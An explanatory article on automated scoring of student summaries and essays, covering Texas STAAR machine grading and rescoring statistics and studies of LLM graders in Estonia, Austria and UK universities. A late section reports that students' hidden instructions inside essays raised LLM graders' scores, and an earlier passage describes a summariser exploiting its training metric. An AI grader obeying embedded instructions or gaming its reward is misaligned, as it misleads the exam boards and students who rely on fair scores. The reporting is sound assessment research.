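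An early version, State the Essence, also gave a score out of 100. On 50 summaries about the Inca and Aztec civilisations, the cosine between summary and source had a correlation of 0.64 with a teacher's grades, compared with 0.69 for a second human grader's marks. For summaries about energy sources, the average correlation with teachers' grades was 0.88 on four topics and 0.32 on the other six, partly because the program used the same threshold for easy and difficult texts.

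The score motivated students, but many tried to raise it "by the cheapest means possible". Small edits could change it a lot, and 100 was fairly easy to reach. Some students stopped revising once they reached it and were upset when their teachers gave them poor grades for organisation and style, which the program didn't measure.

Kintsch and colleagues responded by dropping the overall score, which an exam board could not do. Their 1999 version, Summary Street, instead showed a bar for each section of the source. In trials with 52 students, summaries written with the program got significantly higher grades on the hardest of three texts about ancient civilisations and on the harder of two about the circulatory system. The second result is stronger evidence, because in the first trial the teachers knew which students had used the program. Students who used it did no better on a later test of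 the subject matter.

More than 2,000 teams entered a Kaggle contest on scoring students' summaries that ended in 2023. CommonLit, an online reading programme, supplied the writing. Students in grades 3 to 12 wrote the 11,213 summaries in the final collection, which cover six texts and average 76 words. At least two raters scored each summary on six criteria, and the organisers combined the results into one score for content and another for wording. The wording score covers paraphrasing and the use of language that is not in the source, so a student cannot earn it by copying, which an overlap measure would reward. Raters agreed least on paraphrasing, with a QWK of 0.53, compared with 0.62 to 0.69 for the other criteria.

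Teams in the contest trained their engines on summaries of four texts. The public leaderboard used summaries of a fifth text and the final ranking used summaries of a sixth, so the ranking measured performance on a text outside the training data. On the sixth text, a simple neural scorer that received both the source and the summary had a typical error of 0.48 standard deviations for content and 0.68 for wording. If scores on that text were as spread out as in the whole collection, the scorer accounted for about 77% of the variance in content and 53% in wording.

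### How summary scoring differs from essay scoring

Most essay engines learn from hundreds or thousands of scored essays, but ROUGE usually has a single example of a good summary, called the reference, and no examples of bad ones. It is therefore more likely than essay engines to mark down good work for using different words. But it needs no scored summaries for training, so it cannot learn raters' biases from them, although its scores depend on the choices of whoever wrote the reference.

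The claims in a summary can also be checked against its source, while many essay tasks have nothing comparable. The usual forms of ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore compare the summary only with a reference summary, not with the source. Summary Street does use the source, but only to check coverage, so it would probably miss reversed facts, as the Intelligent Essay Assessor did.

The person who gains from a high summary score is a developer who wants the top place in a results table. Unlike a student, who usually has one attempt at a grade and may know little about the engine, the developer has the exact formula and can run it millions of times. Developers can also exploit the formula without meaning to. Paulus and colleagues wanted better summaries, but their model learned to produce the fragments during training. A summariser trained on a language model's ratings could exploit that model's weaknesses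 in the same way.

On the other hand, a developer's trick has to work on average over thousands of articles, while a student needs to fool an engine only once. Developers can also read a sample of their system's output, as Paulus and colleagues did, and see at once that a high score is wrong, but nobody reads an exam essay if an engine scores it alone and no advisory flags it.

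## The Texas state exam: automated scores challenged by schools

Since December 2023, an automated engine has been the first to score every written answer in English on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), the state's school tests. Only people score the Spanish versions. The engine's score is final for most of the English answers, whereas on the GRE, ETS has a person score every essay and uses e-rater as a check. If a school doubts a STAAR score that only the engine has given, it can ask for a person to read the answer.

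Schools have strong reasons to challenge a low score. A point or two can decide whether a student graduates or has to do remedial work. The results also count toward the A–F ratings of schools and districts, and the state can take over a district if one of its schools fails five years in a row.

### How an answer gets its score

Each reading test has three written answers: a rewrite of a sentence or two, worth 1 point; an answer to a question about a passage, worth up to 2; and an essay, worth up to 10. Two raters each give the essay 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar, and the essay's score is the sum of their ratings. An essay with a 0 for ideas automatically gets a 0 for conventions.

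The testing company Cambium Assessment runs the engine. The Texas Education Agency's technical report *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes features for grammar, spelling, paragraphing and sentence variety, and others for meaning. For each essay question and each of the two qualities, Cambium fits one model to the first rater's scores and another to the second rater's. The engine then combines the two models' probabilities.

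Take an invented essay and its score for conventions:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second model | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A total of 3 can come from 1 + 2 or 2 + 1, so its probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. Three is the most likely total, so the essay gets a 3, although the chance of some other total is 55% by the models' estimates.

Cambium first fits the models to answers from earlier trials of the questions. Shortly after testing ends, it refits them to some of that year's answers, which raters have scored, and rescores everything.

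Some answers then go to raters, whose score replaces the engine's. In spring 2024 this happened to 28.2% of 9.7 million answers. For essays, the routes were:

| Route | Share of essays |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule gives a 0 and nobody reads the essay | About 10% |
| Random selection for a rater | 9.0% |
| Unusual vocabulary or scores, sent to an expert rater | 3.7% |
| Low estimated chance of matching a rater, sent to a rater | 16.5% |
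| The engine's score stands | About 61% |

The fixed rules cover essays that are blank, shorter than nine words, mostly in Spanish, mostly repeated text, or at least 80% copied from the passage or question. Repeating paragraphs, the best trick against e-rater in 2001, would therefore earn a 0 if most of the essay were repeated text. Hardly any essays broke the repetition rule, but 3.9% broke the copying rule.

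These rules differ from what the state had told schools. The Texas Education Agency's letter to districts, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), said that very short, repetitive and copied answers went to trained raters. Most of these answers probably deserve a 0, but the random check seems to leave them out, since its 9.0% is about what a 10% sample of the remaining essays would give.

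### Agreement with raters

The random sample is the best public evidence about the engine's accuracy, because neither schools nor the engine selected the answers and the raters did not see the engine's scores. The engine's score for ideas exactly matched the two raters' total on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade level, with a QWK of 0.86 to 0.92. For conventions, exact agreement was 54% to 61% and QWK was 0.81 to 0.88.

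Raters did not agree perfectly either. The QWK between two raters' scores for ideas was 0.73 to 0.84, while the QWK between the second model's scores and the second rater's was 0.79 to 0.87. By this measure, the engine did slightly better than another rater would have. The comparison slightly overstates the engine's performance, because about 17% of the sampled essays were also used to build or check the final models.

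On essays with low estimated confidence, the engine's QWK with the raters' total for ideas fell to between 0.51 and 0.76, and the two raters' QWK with each other fell to between 0.42 and 0.64. Texas therefore sends human scorers many answers on which people also disagree.

### Cost, and the argument over "AI"

Jake Kobersky, a spokesman for the agency, says scoring essays by hand would take four to five times as many raters, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading*). The added cost would be roughly $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million students who take the reading tests.

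Officials also insist that the engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not "learn" from one answer to the next. An official named Rozunick told The Texas Tribune (2024) that the state was nowhere near using a system that could act autonomously or think for itself.

The Texas engine differs from a chatbot in that it only scores answers to particular questions and cannot write text or follow a new instruction. But learning between answers is a poor way to distinguish the two. A chatbot's model does not normally change between one user's question and the next either, and Cambium refits the Texas engine to new answers during each round of testing. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) said that the engine "is trained" on student answers. The 2024 technical report says "programmed" instead and also refers to "programmed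 human raters", apparently because somebody replaced "trained" throughout.

A school also can't tell from the label whether a score is right, because an engine that never changes can repeat the same mistake on every similar essay.

### The rise in zeros

Essay scores of 0 jumped in December 2023, when the engine scored its first tests. The state blamed other causes: many of the December students were retaking a test they had failed, and a recent redesign had changed the essays and their rubrics.

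Both explanations are plausible, but the published results make them hard to check. Human raters scored all the written answers in spring 2023, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for schools. The December 2023 results differ from that spring's in both the scorer and the mix of students, and from the December 2022 results in both the scorer and the rubric.

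A second, blind reading of the December responses that scored zero would have helped. The state instead told districts how many of their zeros went to blank responses, how many to responses that broke a rule, and how many to responses containing ordinary text. Staff could make an appointment to view the responses in the last group, but during the appointment they could not ask about the scoring or request a rescore.

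The spring 2024 sample is more informative. It shows the percentage of essays that got a 0 for ideas, and therefore a 0 overall, from raters and from the engine:

| Test | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 | English I | English II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 27 | 24 | 47 | 33 | 21 | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Engine | 26 | 18 | 38 | 27 | 20 | 19 | 28 | 21 |

The engine gave fewer zeros than the raters on every test, though the fixed rules added more zeros that are not in the table. The students and questions in December were different, so these results don't settle what happened then, but they are evidence that the engine isn't generally harsher. Dallas's superintendent told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students were getting zeros, depending on the grade. This was a real problem, but raters might have given many of the same scores.

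### More requests and more corrections

A district pays $50 to have a test rescored, and pays nothing if the score changes. A person always does the rescoring. Menchaca reports the number of requests for written answers on the reading tests, and that corrections in 2026 were double the previous year's:

| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | – | – |
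| 2025 | 21,620 | About 6,650 | About 31% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

(The 2025 count is half the 2026 one, and the shares assume that the corrections came from these requests.)

Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in challenges to superintendents telling one another that they could challenge scores. Rachel White, a professor of education policy, thinks teachers increasingly disagree with the scores. Both could be right. The falling success rate fits Matney's explanation, since districts that challenge more tests will probably include weaker cases.

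Some districts' requests led to higher scores. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that 35% of the 5,420 tests Dallas submitted came back with higher scores. In 2026, 34% of more than 5,100 did, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of Menchaca's article. Together with the state's automatic rescores, these increases helped raise the ratings of five Dallas schools.

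Arlington submitted 4,370 requests at a cost of more than $200,000, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. At $50 each, the requests would cost $218,500, so the reported figure probably doesn't account for refunds. After the district appealed, six schools rose by a letter grade and 38 others gained points, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

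In a separate correction in 2026, about 27,200 students got extra credit after the state's annual review of "text entry" questions, where the answer is a number, a word or a short phrase. In this review, experts may decide, for example, to accept "ferst" for "first". *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the engine had scored none of these answers. The review covered more than 1.6 million exams, raised 1.7% of the scores and lowered none. Adding the 27,200 to the 13,300 would mix two kinds of question and two kinds of review.

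### What the rescoring figures can show

The engine had given 58% of the 13,300 scores that were raised, and people had given the rest. In 2024, the engine gave about 72% of all scores. If that share was the same in 2026, its scores were less likely to be raised than those given by people.

The missing number is how many of the challenged scores came from the engine. Treating each request as one answer, three possible shares give very different results:

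| Share of challenged scores from the engine | Engine's scores raised | Raters' scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 27% | 16% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

Even the last row would not show that raters are less accurate, because raters score the harder answers, and any second reader is more likely to disagree about those.

Some scores would go up on rescoring even if nobody had made a clear mistake. In the 2024 random sample, two raters gave the same score for ideas about 64% of the time. If half the disagreements are upward, a new rater would raise about 18% of scores, which is close to the 21% that went up in 2026. Schools also choose low scores to challenge, and a 0 can only stay the same or rise. So a 21% success rate is weak evidence that the engine is faulty. Dallas's 34% is harder to explain this way, and suggests that its staff were good at finding essays that deserved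 higher scores.

Schools also consider how much a higher score would help, which is sensible for the students but means that the tests they choose aren't simply those whose scores look most wrong. North East, a district that made no requests, said it had checked and found that rescoring would not help its scores or ratings. The state now automatically rescores essays when a student is one point short of the next performance level, and one district used its paid requests for students who were two points short.

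Nearly 90% of the about 250 districts and charter networks that requested rescoring had at least one score raised. That share can be high even if most of the rescored tests keep their original scores. A district that sent just ten tests, each with a one-in-five chance of a higher score, would have an 89% chance of at least one increase.

The state's reassuring figure, that fewer than 0.5% of the written answers on the reading tests changed score, is no better. Districts requested rescores for at most about 2% of the tests, so few of the other answers had any chance to change. An unchallenged score may be right, too low without anyone noticing, or too high.

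The figures are least informative about scores that are too high, because a school has no reason to pay $50 to challenge one. Successful gaming produces this kind of error, so if thousands of Texas students had learned to pad their essays, the number of rescoring requests might even fall.

### What random rescoring would add

The state's random sample shows how often the engine scores answers higher or lower than human raters do, so it gives some evidence of how accurate unchallenged scores are. Agreement should be somewhat better on answers scored only by the engine, because the sample includes low-confidence answers that would have gone to a person anyway.

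But a disagreement doesn't show which score was wrong. To find out, the state could sample 2,000 final scores from the engine and 2,000 from raters, have several new raters score each answer without knowing which group it came from, and compare the original score with their average. If 10% of the engine's scores were at least a point too low, the margin of error on that figure would be about 1.3 percentage points. The comparison would also show how many scores were too high.

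The sample should include essays that got a 0 from a fixed rule, and the state should report low-confidence answers separately so that raters aren't blamed for getting the hard ones. Checking a sample would cost far less than scoring every answer by hand. There is little time left to do this on STAAR, which the state will replace starting in the 2027–28 school year, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

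### Australia and Massachusetts

Australia decided against automated scoring before any student's result depended on it. Its test authority had planned to use an engine alongside human markers on the NAPLAN writing test. Perelman opposed the plan in a 2017 report for a teachers' union in New South Wales, and federal and state education ministers rejected it that December. This avoided disputes like those in Texas, but it means there are no live results by which to judge the engine.

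Massachusetts had a different kind of failure in 2025, when an automated system run by the contractor Cognia gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays on state tests, the state's education department told NBC Boston. A teacher in Lowell had noticed that her third-graders' scores did not fit their essays. One essay in the district received a 0 instead of 6 out of 7 points. The department blamed a "temporary technical issue", which does not explain what went wrong, and said all the affected essays had been rescored.

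The state had about 750,000 essays, so the errors affected roughly one in 540. People reread 10% of the machine-scored essays. If those were chosen at random, they would have included about 140 of the bad scores among some 75,000 essays, too few to change the overall agreement between human and machine scores much. The teacher had a better chance of spotting the problem because she knew her students and saw several of the wrong scores together.

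## Large language models as essay graders

The Texas engine needs scored answers to a question before it can grade new ones. A general large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can grade without them because it has already learned from a huge amount of text. An exam board only has to give it the writing task, the rubric and the essay.

This saves the cost of collecting scored essays, but an engine fitted to those essays learns how severe the raters were, because training penalizes scores that are too high or too low on average. A language model has to infer the right severity from the rubric, where words like "clear" and "rich" can be read strictly or leniently. It is also hard to know what a language model's scores depend on, as with earlier neural scorers.

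Rubrics written for people don't always help a language model grade. In *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, grade answers to ten short-answer questions from a Hewlett contest. On four questions, QWK was lower with the expert rubric than with no rubric, though the drops were modest. The largest was from 0.397 to 0.317 and the smallest from 0.690 to 0.689. The rubric helped on the other six questions, in one case raising QWK from 0.431 to 0.642. Rubrics that a program had improved using the model's scoring errors usually did better still, but finding those errors requires answers that people have scored.

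### The Estonian trial exams

Estonian students write an essay in national exams at the end of ninth and twelfth grade. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 781 ninth-grade and 764 twelfth-grade essays from a computer-based trial in spring 2024. The set length was 200 words for ninth grade and 400 for twelfth. Two raters had scored each essay.

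The rubric gives 0 to 3 points for each of nine criteria, 27 in all:

- title and introduction
- use of the source texts
- argument
- conclusion
- vocabulary
- sentence structure
- spelling and word forms
- punctuation
- layout

Some criteria almost amount to counting errors. A ninth-grader gets 3 for punctuation with up to two errors, 2 with three or four, and 1 with five or six. A 3 in argument requires clear supporting claims in a logical order, and each paragraph's conclusion must follow from its examples.

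The study used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Newer models have since surpassed all five. The researchers submitted each essay nine times, once per criterion, so that one score couldn't influence another. In each prompt they described the task and the four score levels and asked for a brief explanation followed by a score, but they included no scored essays. Grading the whole ninth-grade set with GPT-4.1 cost about $20.

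In the table, the average difference is the model's average total minus the raters' average total. The raters' average was 16.1 in ninth grade and 13.9 in twelfth. The average error is the typical distance between the model's total for an essay and the average of the two raters' totals for that essay.

| Model | Average difference | Average error | Totals within the raters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
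| **Ninth grade** | | | |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| **Twelfth grade** | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, told to be stricter | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |

GPT-4.1 was far too lenient with the twelfth-graders, and telling it to be stricter hardly helped. Its totals averaged 4.68 points above the human scores, with an average absolute error of 4.97, so its upward errors came to about 4.8 points per essay and its downward errors to about 0.15. An exam board could remove much of this error by subtracting a fixed amount from every total, but it would need some human scores to set that amount. Subtracting a fixed amount would not help with o4-mini in ninth grade, where the upward and downward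 errors already cancel out.

The "raters' range" in the last column can be wider than the gap between the two raters' totals. Karjus and colleagues added up the lower of the two raters' scores on each criterion, then did the same with the higher scores. If one rater gives 2 on five criteria and 1 on the other four, and the second rater does the reverse, their totals are 14 and 13, but the range runs from 9 to 18. Even by this generous measure, the models' totals were inside the range only 36% to 68% of the time. Karjus and colleagues conclude that the totals were always inside it, which contradicts their own table.

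The comparison on individual criteria is biased against the models. It compares a model's error with each rater's distance from the average of the two raters, which includes that rater's own score. If raters' errors are independent and similar in size, a third rater as good as the first two would be about 1.7 times as far from the average as they are. A model that looks somewhat worse than the raters may therefore be about as good as another rater.

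The results by criterion are fairly good. In ninth grade, the average error was below 1 point on nearly every criterion. On vocabulary, where the raters often disagreed, the models' errors were close to the raters'.

For the five criteria on language and layout, Karjus and colleagues also built older-style engines, fitted to the raters' scores using 108 features. These did at least as well as the language models, and clearly better on punctuation, spelling and layout. The punctuation engines needed only three features each, based on corrections by an automatic grammar checker. When the raters gave 1 and 2, the older engines could predict 1.5, which gave them an advantage over the language models, which gave only whole numbers. The researchers had no such engine for argument or use of sources, where a language model should have the most to offer.

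Their tests for bias measured only whether a model was lenient or severe overall. They knew the students' sex but did not report whether any model scored boys and girls differently from the raters. E-rater's average scores on the GRE were almost identical to human raters', yet it scored some groups much too high, so a small average difference is not evidence that a model scores each group as raters do.

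Human grading of the real exam is far from perfect too. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 twelfth-grade essays needed a third reading because the first two scores were more than 30% apart. Of 96 appeals, 60% raised the score, though students presumably appealed grades they thought were wrong.

### The Austrian exams

Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, got much worse results on school-leaving exams in German. They used 101 exams with two texts each, such as a literary interpretation and a letter to the editor. One examiner had graded every text for content, structure, style and language on the Austrian scale, from 1 (best) to 5 (fail). These grades combine into a final grade.

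The researchers chose four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mixtral gave almost every text a 3, and DeepSeek-R1 never gave anything better than a 3. Mixtral failed to return a usable answer for 44 of the exams, DeepSeek-R1 for 50 and Qwen3 for 11. Only Llama 3.3 worked reliably, so they used it for the remaining tests.

With the rubric alone, Llama's final grade matched the examiner's 20.8% of the time. Picking one of the five grades at random would match 20% of the time. The researchers then expanded the instruction to include examples of exams that the examiner had already graded.

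| What Llama received | Exact agreement on final grade | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 20.8% | 0.29 |
| Rubric and the most similar graded exam | 30.8% | 0.48 |
| Rubric and three graded exams (excellent, average, failed) | 25.7% | 0.40 |
| The same three exams, with step-by-step reasoning | 32.8% | 0.23 |

In the second half of the table, Llama had to grade each example before it received the examiner's grade, so that it could adjust. Step-by-step reasoning gave the highest exact agreement of all the set-ups, 32.8%, but the lowest QWK, so its misses must have been larger. No whole number of matches out of 101 gives 32.8%, but 19 out of 58 does, and the other figures for that set-up also fit a total of 58. With so few exams, its lead over the same set-up without reasoning could easily be luck. The best agreement on any single criterion was 40.6%, for the structure of the first text.

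Part of the contrast with Estonia comes from the measures. Kubesch and colleagues counted exact matches, while Karjus and colleagues measured distance, and a model that is typically 2.7 points off on a 27-point scale won't match many totals exactly either. But the Austrian QWK figures are poor by any standard, and there are several likely reasons:

- The open models were small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and were probably weaker than the commercial ones.
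- The Estonian students typed their essays. The Austrian exams had been printed, redacted and scanned again, and the software that turned the scans into text added errors that could pass for the students' own.
- The Estonian models were compared with the average of two raters, and the Austrian ones with a single examiner, whose errors all counted against them.
- Interpreting a literary text may be harder to grade than a short argument about teenagers' eating habits.

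Nobody has run the same models on both sets of exams, so it is impossible to say how much each of these matters.

### The same models at three universities

Even strong models do much better in some places than in others, so better models are unlikely to solve the problem on their own. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a May 2026 report from a project led by the University of Cambridge, compares GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with human markers on 761 psychology essays from 125 volunteers at three British universities. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instruction on a fifth of the essays, kept the best for each model and combined the three models' marks.

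| University | Same degree class as the markers | Average difference in marks, out of 100 | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The differences may come from the assignments, the students or the marking. OpRaise had only each essay's official mark, so it couldn't check whether two markers in Manchester would have agreed with each other better.

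The models agreed with one another much more than with the human markers, and QWK was above 0.74 for every pair of models. Gemini and Claude also gave nearly all essays the same mark when they graded them a second time. This consistency is useful, but the models seem to share many of their errors, which limits what an exam board can gain by averaging their marks.

One error the models shared was marking too close to the middle. Every model gave several points less than the markers to essays the markers had given a 75, and several points more to those they had given a 50. Some of this would happen even with a perfect grader, since an essay with a very high mark often had a generous marker. But chance can't explain all of it. If 60% of the variance in the markers' marks reflected real differences in quality, a perfect grader's marks would still have about 77% of the markers' spread. Gemini's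 marks for the Cambridge essays had 47% of the markers' spread. Telling the models about the usual spread of marks didn't solve the problem.

### Choosing the better of two essays

A grader that only has to compare essays can't be too lenient. This is the idea behind comparative judgement, the method used by No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools. Judges see two pieces of writing and choose the better one. A statistical model then places every piece on a scale, usually with a formula like this:

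probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the positions of the two pieces. If A is one unit above B, the model expects a judge to choose A 73% of the time. At two units, it expects 88%.

In April 2026, after a year of using language models as judges, Christodoulou and Wheadon reported in *The black box of AI assessment* that two people choose the same piece of creative writing about 85% of the time, and that the AI judges agreed with people 82% to 83% of the time. Christodoulou is director of education and Wheadon chief executive of a company that sells AI judging.

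These percentages look far better than the Austrian ones partly because random choices between two stories would match a judge's half the time. Agreement also depends on how much the paired stories differ in quality, since almost anyone can tell a very good story from a very bad one.

Accuracy can be roughly estimated from these agreement rates if we assume that every pair has a better piece and that judges make mistakes independently. Two people who are each right 92% of the time would then agree about 85% of the time, because they are usually both right and occasionally both wrong. An AI judge that agrees with either of them 82% to 83% of the time would be right about 88% or 89% of the time, which is a little worse than a person but close enough to be useful.

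Christodoulou and Wheadon also report that the AI judges' results showed children's writing improving with age, quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research had found. When the company split schools between AI and human judges, children's results were about equally consistent from one session to the next in both groups. Both findings are encouraging, but a judge that only measured length might produce something similar, because older children write more and some children always write more than others. The company's reviews of individual essays help address this concern, because Christodoulou found that most of the big disagreements between AI and human judges came from people pressing the wrong button or being put off by bad handwriting.

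Christodoulou also reports finding no systematic way to game the AI judges. This conclusion seems to be based mostly on trying to think of tricks, and the article lists tests with adversarial inputs as future work. Until someone runs such tests, it is weak evidence that the judges can't be gamed, because earlier neural scorers also looked sound before researchers gave them altered essays.

### Length and fluency

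OpRaise found signs that language models reward style. The models' marks rose with an essay's length, vocabulary range, sentence complexity and number of links between ideas. Vocabulary had the strongest effect. The human markers' marks had almost no relationship with any of these, so the markers didn't generally consider the longer essays better.

The University of Cambridge's press release, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), describes this as rewarding "style over substance", which is a bit strong for effects that were mostly small and came from a single subject. Still, the rewarded properties are close to those Page counted in the 1960s, even though nobody programmed the grader to use them.

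Length can also make a fair grader seem to ignore factual errors. No More Marking's *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)* reports that essays with more false statements got better scores on average. The company thinks this has little to do with AI, since it had seen something similar with writing rubrics years earlier. Pupils who write longer, more ambitious essays have more chances to get something wrong.

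A reference answer seems to protect a grader from simple tricks. Khatore (2025), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, found that simple changes to the text generally didn't fool a model that compared short answers with a correct one. Essay questions have no single correct answer to use in this way.

### Essays written by language models

Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models write a total of 2,000 essays on two GRE tasks. ETS's raters scored them without knowing that a machine had written any, and e-rater scored them too. These are five of the ten writers:

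| Writer | Raters' average | e-rater's average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 |

E-rater gave all ten models higher average scores than the human raters did. The usual explanation is that e-rater overrates essays with excellent language and shallow content, which fits most of the models. It doesn't fit the original Llama, which wrote the worst essays and had the biggest gap. Raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher.

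The machine-written essays did better on e-rater's language features than 200 essays that people had written for the same tasks in 2021, according to Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*. Hao wants future engines to give more weight to evidence and reasoning, and to screen for machine-written text where an exam forbids it. The problem mainly affects homework and other unsupervised writing. The machine-written essays came from models of 2023 and 2024, and newer models may well argue better.

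E-rater is not a language model, so these results don't show whether a language model would also overrate such essays. The closest test is in the Estonian study, where GPT-4.1 wrote 20 twelfth-grade essays using the rubric rewritten as advice, then graded them under the stricter instruction. It gave 19 essays the full 27 points and one essay 26. The same grader gave the students an average of 18.2. The human raters had awarded 27 points only nine times in 764 essays, and no essay received 27 from both raters.

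The essays may have deserved their near-perfect scores, GPT-4.1 may overrate text in its own style, or the rubric may be easy to satisfy for a writer who treats it as a checklist. No person graded these 20 essays, so the experiment can't distinguish among these explanations. The GRE raters found GPT-4's essays competent but rarely outstanding, which is a reason to doubt the near-perfect scores, although the exam and the language were different. Having human raters and a second model grade the same essays without knowing who wrote them would be a simple way to find out.

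### Instructions hidden in essays

Unlike the older engines, a language model may follow instructions that a student writes into the essay. E-rater measures a sentence addressed to the grader as it measures any other sentence. A language model receives the exam board's instructions and the essay as one text, and its developers have trained it to follow instructions.

Karjus and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on 100 ninth-grade essays, without safeguards. Every score rose, by an average of 6.4 points out of 27. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested five language models as graders in *Important** You should give me full credits!* and found that an average of 56.9% of attempts raised the score.

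In the same study, a warning in the grader's instructions reduced the problem somewhat, and a separate model that screened answers for hidden instructions reduced it more, but neither stopped every attempt.

A human reader is likely to notice a sentence telling the grader what to do. At No More Marking, people make 10% of the judgements, which is enough for human judges to see every piece twice and report anything strange. The company also suggests telling students that people will see their work, to discourage them from inserting such instructions.

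How much a human reader helps depends on how the exam combines the scores. Estonia's present rules average two raters' scores and require a third reading if they are more than 30% apart. If that means 30% of the full 27 points, the limit is 8.1 points. If a language model replaced one of the raters, a gain of 6.4 points in its score could avoid a third reading, and the student would keep half of the gain. Under the rule ETS described for the GRE in 2014, the student would gain nothing, because the engine's score never counted towards the result.

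### Human oversight and the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its high-risk category includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes or decide who gets into a school or university. Their developers and users will have duties that include managing risks, documenting the system and making sure that people oversee it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists education among the uses affected. Estonia plans to hold its ninth-grade exam on computers from 2027, so the first may take place before the duties apply.

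Karjus and colleagues interpret the Act as ruling out fully automated grading of important exams. They suggest either having a person and a model both grade each essay, with a moderator settling large differences, or having the model grade first while people concentrate on borderline or unusual essays. The second option is cheaper, but it resembles how Texas chooses which answers its raters see, and a wrong score could go unchecked if it didn't look unusual.

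OpRaise warns that busy markers may defer to the model's mark, so oversight may be weaker than it seems even when a person reads every essay. An exam board can reduce this risk by hiding the model's mark until the person has given one, as Texas did with its random sample.
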